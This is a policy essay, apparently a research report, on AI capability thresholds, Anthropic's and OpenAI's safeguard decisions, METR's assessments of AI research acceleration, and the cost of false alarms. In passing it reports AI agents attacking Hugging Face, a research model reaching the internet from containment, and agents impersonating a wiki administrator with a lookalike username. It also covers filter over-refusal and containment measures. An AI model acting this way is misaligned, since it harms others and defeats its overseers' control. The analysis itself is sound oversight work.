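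Suppose a company will accept at most a one-in-1,000 chance each year that one of its agents causes a major break-in. It estimates a 10% chance that an agent will be in a position to attempt one and a 5% chance that the company's controls will then fail. If the agent succeeded in 20% of such attempts, the yearly risk would be 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or one in 1,000. The company would set its capability threshold at a 20% success rate in a realistic hacking test, or lower to leave a safety margin. If it later found that its controls failed 10% of the time, the threshold would have to fall to 10%.

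The advantage is that the company uses the doubtful numbers while designing the threshold, when people can examine and dispute them. When a result arrives, the company only has to check whether the model crossed the threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) also advises companies to agree on capability thresholds during the design phase rather than debate them during the evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* supports capability thresholds because they are easier to measure than risk, although the forum represents the companies that would have to meet them.

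Aviation offers an example of a direct risk threshold backed by good estimates. US regulators allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing, according to an OECD article also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Engineers have long records of how aircraft parts fail, but AI developers have no comparable records. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) also warns that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

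Koessler and colleagues would choose how much margin to leave by weighing false alarms against misses, so their method needs the same C and L as the cost-ratio rule. They would also use several thresholds, each with a different response. Since companies may undercount harm to other people, there is a good case for having regulators set the acceptable level of risk.

Companies could also show their uncertainty more openly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which break a risk into linked factors and give each one a probability that depends on the others. For phishing, the factors might include how convincing an AI-written message is and how many messages an attacker can send. When new evidence changes one estimate, the estimate of the overall risk changes too. Separating the factors makes a weak assumption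 easier to find, but the result is only as reliable as the estimates people put in.

Anterola and colleagues applied Koessler and colleagues' approach to hacking, using Claude Mythos Preview as the reference for ability. As a rough limit, they used $1 billion of expected extra damage a year, a figure from a California law that applies it to single incidents. Under their central assumptions, the model's developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what unrestricted public access would give them. They chose many of the inputs by judgement, and their baseline for worldwide cybercrime losses is uncertain by a factor of ten.

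Public access without further safeguards stays above the limit across that whole range, so a company could rule it out on these rough numbers. Whether access for vetted customers is acceptable depends on which baseline the company uses and how effective it estimates its vetting to be. The company would have to measure how often criminals get through its vetting before it could rely on these numbers to approve that access.

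## What developers did when tests could not settle the question

AI companies first tightened safeguards without proof of danger over concerns about biological weapons rather than autonomy. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added the stronger protections that its policy calls ASL-3. These include filters that check conversations as they happen, vetting for customers who need an exemption from the filters, and better defences against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic explains in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) that Opus 4's test results had improved so much that it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for these protections. It could still rule out that need for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same release, which kept the ordinary safeguards.

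OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5 in August 2025. It treated the model as "High" in biological capability, which requires extra safeguards under its framework, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to *AI and Biological Risk*, an online forecasting essay, the two companies had published the most thorough evaluations of this risk so far, but even those did not settle the question.

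Both companies acted on a measure using the rule-out design, in which doubt counts in favour of safeguards. By February 2026, Anthropic had extended ASL-3 protection to its newer Opus and Sonnet models, so the precaution had become routine. Later evidence revealed a gap in the safeguards rather than proof about the models. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, describes Anthropic's disclosure that one group of users had gone without the biological filters for almost a year because a label marking their traffic as internal had switched the filters off. The traffic came from a vendor's human-feedback work, which involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

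### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

Anthropic faced similar doubt about AI research automation in February 2026, and this time it decided that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, which was then the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of 45 hard problems in a software benchmark on average, and it saturated or nearly saturated most of an internal suite of machine-learning tasks. It scored 0.613 on another internal suite, which used scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's own researchers had worked on. The suite's designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out that a model could match an entry-level researcher.

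Once a model scores just over a rule-out line, the test can no longer rule out that it could do a researcher's job, though the score doesn't show that it could. Anthropic needed other evidence and relied mainly on its survey of 16 technical staff. Earlier surveys had focused on the model's heaviest users, so this one included people in infrastructure and maintenance roles. The median respondent felt twice as productive with the model, and individual estimates ranged from 1.3 to eight times. Staff thought the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked enough context about the company to set priorities.

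Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. The company rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low", and the 0.613 score triggered no stronger safeguards. The 0.6 line was one designer's judgement, so overriding it may have been reasonable. But a line offers little protection if the developer can turn to a softer measure once a model crosses it.

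### METR's objections to the survey

METR's review, published in May 2026, objected to the coarse answer options and questioned how Anthropic had arrived at none out of 16. Five respondents had first answered something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been judging an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not recheck the 11 reassuring answers in the same way. Rechecking only the alarming answers can make a survey more reassuring but never more alarming, even if every conversation is fair. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these employees hard, although it saw only summaries of what they said.

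One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. The questionnaire may also have encouraged reassuring answers. METR pointed out that the questionnaire's title included the safety level at stake, and that the key question appeared in a table about abilities Anthropic did not expect to see.

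METR's broader objection was that AI could speed up progress enormously without replacing every researcher. If agents did all the engineering and ran and analysed every experiment, a few people choosing the research direction might produce advances much faster than before. Anthropic had asked whether AI could replace a researcher, so the objection would have applied even to a perfect survey.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic's decision looks right in hindsight, but the best evidence for it, including those months of public use, came after Anthropic had decided. METR advised the company to survey more people, let them answer with any percentage, and report earlier signs of acceleration,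 such as more efficient algorithms.

### Changes to the threshold

Anthropic also changed the threshold itself. The survey had asked about one entry-level researcher. Version 3 of the company's policy, under which it wrote the February report, instead describes AI that can fully automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of online notes, version 3.1 specified that a model would cross the threshold if it could replace the entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The July 2026 version kept both criteria but measured the doubling against the fastest earlier rate.

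Some of these changes made the threshold harder to cross, because replacing a whole research staff is far more difficult than replacing one junior employee. Others made it easier, such as the acceleration route, which covers the case that worried METR, in which people still choose the direction and AI does most of the rest.

Anthropic mainly fears a runaway process in which AI improves by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year, according to its August report as quoted by Mowshowitz. The company said it set the line where it did because a doubled pace would not itself be the catastrophe but could be an early warning of that process.

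Anthropic gives a ninefold improvement each year as an example of normal progress. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement in a year would require about 3.1 times the normal pace (log 1,000 / log 9). If both figures use the same units, progress would need to speed up by only about another 57% after the early warning to reach the bottom of the range that Anthropic fears. Reaching the top would require about 10.5 times the normal pace, so the safety margin could be small or fairly large.

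Mowshowitz found the new wording for AI research harder to parse but acceptable. He objects to the habit of rewording. He expects that if a model technically crosses a line but seems harmless, its developer will change the line or find a way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it is technically below the line. These decisions might be sensible, but outsiders could not rely on a promise made in advance. Mowshowitz accepts that companies should sometimes relax a rule when they have good evidence, but he wants a much higher bar for doing so when a model is about to cross the line.

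This objection is hard to dismiss because the July version took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's next risk assessment covered the models it had on 15 July. There is no evidence that the company reworded the threshold to keep those models below it, and measuring against the fastest earlier rate is a defensible choice. But the dates were only a week apart, so outsiders could not see how the new rule worked in practice before it applied to those models.

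### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an unreleased system, Model 2, which the company described as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. To judge whether a model could replace its researchers, Anthropic used CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root causes of problems that staff had already solved in their own work. Anthropic removed the problems that Claude Mythos Preview solved reliably and estimated that a model able to replace the research staff would score about 85%.

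Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Model 2 62.8%, so none of them was close to the line. Model 2 led Mythos 5 by 12.5 percentage points on this test. On AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index, it led by only 1.5 points, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. He suspects that the index understates the capability of a model built for internal research.

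The acceleration route was much harder to judge. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) had considered Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Research output does not necessarily rise in proportion to code, but Kwa calculated that if the new code was as good and concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's total output under every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagreed. Even if Kwa was right, doubling each researcher's output is not enough to double the pace of AI progress, which also depends on computing power.

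The public version of the August report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The news site SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident than before that it was below the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed more doubt. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up of more than two seemed plausible.

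METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is 1.5% below the threshold of two, but nobody can measure this quantity to within 10%. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic concluded that its models had not crossed the threshold, and raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" to "low". The conclusion had practical consequences, because the company's policy lists projects that it plans to finish by the time a model reaches the line:

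- ambitious research into protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- complete logs of critical AI development, with AI searching them for problems
- systematic assessments of how Claude tends to behave
- an internal team that finds more ways around the safeguards than outside bounty hunters do

If the models had already crossed the threshold, these projects were late. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was not close to completing all of them, and that even completing them would do nothing about some of the dangers the company itself describes, such as one group gaining too much power.

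### METR's November assessment

METR published two documents about Anthropic on 5 November 2026. In its review of the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The larger document is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks from 12 August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, mainly for analysing the data. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

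Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers ability at well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how closely that ability tracks real-world performance. AP (2026) left out this qualification when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

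The estimate changes considerably with the method:

| Basis for the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

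The interval in the main analysis accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Most of the range from 1.1 to 2.9 came from varying the assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the benchmark tasks, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

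In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. Including unreleased internal models makes a lasting change more plausible. METR dated these models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, so holding back a public release can't delay the date.

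In February, Anthropic reported that the pace of progress had been "relatively steady". If METR's dates are right, progress had already been faster for about four months by then. Anthropic had stated low confidence in its judgement and had few new models to base it on. A measure of acceleration needs data from several models after a change in pace to distinguish a new trend from one unusually good model.

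### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

With a measured pace of 1.9 and an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, the true figure could be above or below the threshold of two. Anthropic could wait under a rule-in design, but under a rule-out design it should already have treated the threshold as crossed. The case for doing so is strong when the threshold is only an early warning and the response is mostly better security and monitoring.

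The cause of the acceleration matters too. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the extra progress, AI would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. That is enough under the July wording, which requires only that AI be a plausible explanation for much of the doubling, but not if automation must cause all of it. The wording could therefore matter as much as any remaining error in the benchmark scores.

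In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She also estimated how much faster researchers must work to double the overall pace. Anthropic's example of normal progress shows how the calculation works.

In that example, computing power and better methods each contribute a factor of three in a normal year. Doubling the pace requires an 81-fold improvement in a year, so if computing power still only triples, better methods must supply the remaining factor of 27. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, researchers would have to make three years' worth of these improvements in one year. Cotra's own range is two to three times the old rate, which allows for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

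Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes labour and experiments matter about equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the rate then requires nine times as much labour, and doubling it requires four times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra's current figure is perhaps ten times, with a wide margin for error.

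Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal emoji polls, reporting on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and small changes to Cotra's assumptions would change her figure a lot. Bot Mutiny also reports that, according to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". Most of the speed-up therefore came from people working with AI.

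Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. METR had looked at evidence on these bottlenecks, but readers could not see the details.

Cotra reported on 6 November that Anthropic had stated, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the filing of 10 November, the company stated that it had met the threshold. METR's assessment appeared between the two statements, though this does not show that it caused the change. Anthropic had moved from "not yet" to "met" in about three months, while the published estimates differed by less than their margin of error.

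### What outsiders could not check

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the kinds of material it could not describe, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In May, METR had advised Anthropic to report measures of algorithmic efficiency. By November, METR had seen evidence of this kind, but it was still not public.

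Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. This is a serious reason, because publishing a method for faster AI research could cause the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. But a company with commercial secrets would give the same reason anyway, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material would have helped a rival. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

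METR was able to publish its conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered to those conclusions. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Seeing that evidence might not have settled the question for readers, but other experts could at least have debated METR's interpretation.

Anthropic redacted far more when METR had deeper access, although the company's formal rights over the text were no greater. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions. For the 11-week assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR had seen much more of that information, and readers had to take much more on trust.

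Several other facts affect that trust. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. To its credit, METR disclosed all of this itself, but it is not fully independent of a company whose permission it needs to return.

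### Pauses after incidents and a delay by choice

OpenAI twice paused some of its work for reasons that did not involve a threshold. On 18 August 2026, about five weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

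*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes OpenAI made. The company now runs its most advanced training without live internet access and continually uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

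These responses followed incidents, and an autonomy score would have added little. Once a model has reached the internet from a system meant to contain it, its developer has direct evidence that the containment failed and can fix it whatever the model's time horizon. But this approach requires a failure to happen first, which was tolerable in OpenAI's cases because the damage was limited.

Anthropic's largest interruption was a delay of at least six weeks, until January, to the main training of its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the training to improve security and alignment. No preset score triggered the delay, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers need to slow down enough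 to get through a dangerous period safely. He also proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Anthropic had stated three weeks earlier that it met its threshold for AI research, and the evidence of acceleration probably influenced its decision to delay for six weeks. But the company had not promised a six-week delay if the pace doubled, and it could have chosen two weeks or none without breaking a commitment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities. This wait is the easiest of these steps to apply consistently because it requires no judgement about how dangerous a model is.

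Over the two years, the measures led most directly to filters and tighter security, which let development continue. Companies stopped training in response to incidents or on executives' judgement. This is partly reasonable, because a doubtful score justifies a minor precaution more easily than a disruptive one. It also means outsiders could not have used the companies' published thresholds to predict when training would stop or for how long.

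Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Their median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. A likely reason is that smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so the training run can begin in January with better methods than it would have had in November. Rival companies also keep working. The delay therefore does little to slow AI as a whole, and its value depends mainly on how much Anthropic improves its security and alignment before the run begins.

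## What false alarms cost and when they cost credibility

If Anthropic's next model turns out to be harmless, the six-week training delay will still have set back the company's work, and people may be less likely to believe its next warning. Accountants could in principle calculate the cost of the delay, but lost credibility is harder to measure. Researchers who study weather warnings have tried, and their results are more mixed than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

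### Direct costs

US tornado warnings show how large the direct cost of a warning system can be. Between 1996 and 2004, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under these warnings, time that *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* values at $2.7 billion. About three in four of the warnings are false alarms. If the false alarms lasted as long and covered as many people as the correct warnings, they accounted for about $2 billion of that. Forecasters at the time warned whole counties, including people many miles from the storm, so they could have reduced the cost by warning smaller areas.

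AI developers have published only partial figures on false alarms, and some of the best concern blocked legitimate use. *Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic paper from early 2025, reported that a set of filters against weapons-related questions refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The rise in refusals was small enough to be due to chance, but at that rate a service with a million conversations a day would turn away about 3,800 more of them, nearly all harmless. Filters against hacking probably block more legitimate work, because defenders and attackers use many of the same techniques.

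Security requirements that would hardly slow a company with thousands of staff can halt research at a small one. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), points out that some companies with fewer than 30 employees do frontier AI research. One person told Painter that meeting the proposed requirements might mean stopping research and moving the whole team of 30 onto security. Painter gives no cost figure, but if the work took three months, it would use seven and a half person-years.

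This spending is useful even if the model proves harmless, because better security also protects the company's other secrets. Painter has seen if-then commitments lead companies to hire additional security and safety staff, because managers realised that unfinished safeguards could delay the next model.

Nobody has reliably estimated the harm from delaying a release or losing ground to a less careful rival, but it is possible to set a rough limit on the time lost. If a developer led its rivals by three months and stopped all work for six weeks, it would lose half its lead. Anthropic should lose less than that from its delay because its smaller-scale research continues.

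The harm from losing a lead depends on what rivals do with it. Painter describes a developer that believes other companies' models can already cause a catastrophe. Stopping might then protect nobody, and could increase the danger if the developer's own work would have helped. Early proposals for safety policies included an escape clause that let such a developer continue if it told the authorities that the overall risk was intolerable and pressed for government action. The clause deals with a real problem, but a developer could also use it as an excuse to continue whenever it feared falling behind.

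### What tornado records show about crying wolf

The "cry wolf" claim is that people respond less to warnings after false alarms. Weather researchers test it using the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that are false alarms. The ratio is about 75% for US tornado warnings and would be slightly higher, at 83%, for the imaginary AI test in the earlier example.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, allowing for other differences between the areas. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The paper also estimated that a fall in the national ratio over the period had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

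Forecasters who wait for stronger evidence before warning give fewer false alarms, but they also miss more tornadoes and leave people less time to shelter. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and shorter notice had effects of about the same size, so moving the threshold in either direction would probably not have saved lives, but better forecasts would have.

The study's main weakness is that it counted casualties without observing how people responded to warnings, so places with many false alarms might have had more deaths for some reason the analysis missed. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer to observing behaviour by surveying 804 people within a month of a tornado warning in their county. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. The researchers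 estimated that if half the people in one county acted, about 45% of similar people would act in a county whose ratio was ten percentage points higher. The link was stronger for taking shelter than for looking up more information.

However, when asked to rate how common false alarms were in their area from 1 to 10, 65% of people answered 1 or 2, although more than half of all warnings were false in most areas. Their answers did not track the actual ratio once other factors were taken into account, and did not predict their behavior. It is hard to see how people could lose faith because of false alarms they had not noticed. Trainor and colleagues urged considerable caution about their finding.

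*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a later and larger study, did not find the effect. It used four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. On average, respondents estimated the local false-alarm ratio at 39%, when the true average was about 87%. The true ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, perhaps because people who shelter are more likely to remember that nothing happened.

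This is weaker evidence against the cry-wolf effect than the size of the sample suggests. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, and many of them therefore had no accurate local warnings to compare with. Participants also reported their own behaviour from memory. Still, they reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during the warning, and no more anger, which does not fit the cry-wolf story.

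In some places, people have largely stopped responding to an alarm that was repeatedly wrong. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, where the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded and found that nobody else was coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Carnation is only one case, so it illustrates how severe the effect can become without establishing how common it is.

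### Experiments on false alarms

Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports an experiment in which 2,000 people in the UK played ten rounds of a game where extreme weather could wipe out their 500 points. Each round, they saw a forecast and stated how much they would pay for protection. For the first nine rounds, one group had accurate forecasts, another had many false alarms and a third had many missed alarms, and in the last round all three had accurate forecasts.

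| Forecasts in the first nine rounds | Average offer after a warning | Average offer after no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Many false alarms | 305 points | 170 points |
| Many misses | 349 points | 202 points |

People in the false-alarm group experienced false alarms in 48% of rounds, compared with 13% in the accurate group, but offered only about 8% less after the next warning. Misses made people more cautious whether or not there was a warning. In every group, the stated probability of extreme weather influenced offers more than the history of errors did. The stakes were low, since each player could lose at most £5, and extreme weather occurred in about half of all rounds. People might react differently to a danger they have never seen.

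*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested whether a higher threshold for warnings would restore compliance. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the cut-off under the cost-ratio rule was a 20% chance of frost. A computer recommended salting at this cut-off for some participants and at 10%, 30% or 40% for others.

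People made worse decisions when the computer advising them about frost gave very many or very few false alarms. Raising the alarm threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on how often they followed the advice, but showing the probability of frost beside the advice improved both their compliance and their decisions. This suggests that an AI developer worried about losing credibility through false alarms might first try stating the confidence behind an alarm before making the alarm harder to trigger.

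People may also fail to act when they are given only a probability. In an earlier version of the road-salting task, people who saw a probability just above the cut-off salted less often than people who saw only a forecast temperature. Most people don't see a 20% chance of frost as a reason to act, and many AI warnings will involve much lower probabilities.

In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) compared plain recommendations with probabilities by having 240 students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss. Recommendations worked better when the right choice was the one players would have made anyway. Probabilities worked better when players needed to choose differently, because recommendations lost more credibility after false alarms. Giving players both captured most of the benefits of each.

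To act on an AI alarm, a company usually has to change its plan to carry on, and probabilities helped most in such cases. A useful alarm might therefore include both an estimate, such as a 5% to 15% chance that the model can break out of its test environment, and a recommendation to cut the model's internet access because a break-out would be so much worse than a slower test.

Together, the experiments support a small cry-wolf effect. The casualty study allows for a larger one but is less direct, and the two surveys disagree. This evidence is a good reason to word alarms carefully, but not to wait for certainty before raising them.

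### The swine flu campaign and the 88 alleged false alarms

A false alarm can also do damage when the precaution itself harms people. In early 1976, a new strain of swine flu infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, a US Army base in New Jersey, and killed one. It resembled the virus that experts then blamed for the pandemic of 1918. In March, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people received the vaccine between October and December, but the epidemic never came.

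Doctors then noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Later estimates put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which would be roughly 400 extra cases. That risk would have been well worth taking in a severe pandemic, but no pandemic came, so the vaccine had little benefit to offset it. The government stopped the campaign in December.

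The health secretary later asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they criticised officials for deciding more than they needed to at the start. The government could have made and stored the vaccine, then started injections only if the virus spread. The review also found that officials had not set out what evidence would make them reconsider, and had paid too little attention to the long-term credibility of their institutions. The worry about the virus was reasonable, but officials had tied it to a single national programme, which made it hard to change course when the virus failed to spread.

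The swine flu campaign is also one of the few confirmed cases in the best-known study of regulatory false alarms, a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They examined 88 cases that people had described as needless regulation of a health or environmental risk, and judged only four to be false alarms. The other three were restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and the response to a disease of American maize. In many of the remaining cases, the risk was real, scientists had not settled the question, or no regulator had acted on the alarm.

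Hansen and Tickner's finding is good evidence against treating every well-known complaint about over-regulation as proven, but it doesn't show that only 4 in 88 precautions are unnecessary. They collected cases that critics had already named, so their sample left out wasteful rules that nobody had written about. They also didn't count a case as a false alarm while its science was unsettled, even though the science on a harmless product can stay unsettled for decades.

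The wider project has a more basic selection problem. The European Environment Agency added the chapter to fill an acknowledged gap in its first volume, published in 2001, and most of the cases across the two volumes are misses, in which people had early warnings and did nothing. According to a Cambridge Network commentary, the first volume covered concerns that people dismissed at first and that later proved justified. Readers can learn a great deal from such a collection about why people ignore warnings, but they cannot use it to estimate what share of early warnings turn out to be right.

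### GPT-2 and the charge of self-interest

In AI, the wait to release GPT-2 is remembered as a false alarm. OpenAI announced the model, which could write passable news articles, in February 2019. It withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam. It released a much smaller version and said that withholding the full model was an experiment and might prove to be the wrong decision. In August, two graduate students published a replica they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

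The false alarm over GPT-2 did only modest direct harm. Outside researchers waited nine months for the full model, or six if they used the students' copy. The worry was premature but not foolish, since people later used more capable models for all three purposes. But many people remember only that a company called a model too dangerous to release and then released it without disaster, which gives them a reason to discount the next warning.

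Some critics argue that alarming results serve the companies that publish them. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to suit itself. A month later, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a largely automated spying campaign. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, responded that people were using dubious studies to frighten politicians into regulating open models out of existence.

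AI companies do have an incentive to raise alarms, because an alarming test result advertises how capable a product is, and the rules that follow may be easier for a large company to meet than for a small one. In a filing for a share sale, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI research, and faster research is also a selling point to investors. But companies face legal penalties for misleading investors in such filings, and meeting the threshold obliges Anthropic to do expensive work. Critics can have interests too. Meta, for example, had published open models that strict regulation might have restricted.

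Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, dislikes much of the language that companies and journalists use. He thinks "rogue" makes software sound human, which is good for headlines but likely to hide the important issues. He still treats the incidents of 2026 as serious, which shows that people can reject a dramatic description of an event and accept the evidence that it happened.

### Credibility lost through misses and moved thresholds

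A developer can also lose credibility by failing to warn. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) surveyed people in a large US region about tornado warnings. People who thought the system had more false alarms or missed more tornadoes trusted the weather service less, and those with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a future warning. The survey asked about a hypothetical warning, so it measured intentions rather than behaviour. The results suggest that a warning service cannot protect its credibility simply by issuing fewer warnings.

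In an experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, misses made players spend more on protection, even after a warning, but those players also paid less attention to whether the warning gave a high or low probability. If AI causes harm without warning, the public might similarly demand strong precautions against every model, including those with reassuring test results. A developer could then no longer convince people that a particular model is safe.

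Concealing a miss makes it worse. Moody describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on their tasks. In May 2026, some of them began posing as one of its administrators by replacing the Latin "e" in the username with a nearly identical Cyrillic letter. The incident became public only in September, although OpenAI had apparently known about it for months. Prompt disclosure would have been embarrassing, but the delay gave people reason to wonder what else they had not heard about.

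A false alarm may make people doubt the test. When a model reaches a threshold and the developer moves it by rewording its promise, as Mowshowitz complained Anthropic did, people may instead doubt that any result would make the company act. A better test would not remove that doubt, because they would no longer expect the developer to act on its results.

### Where the comparison with weather fails

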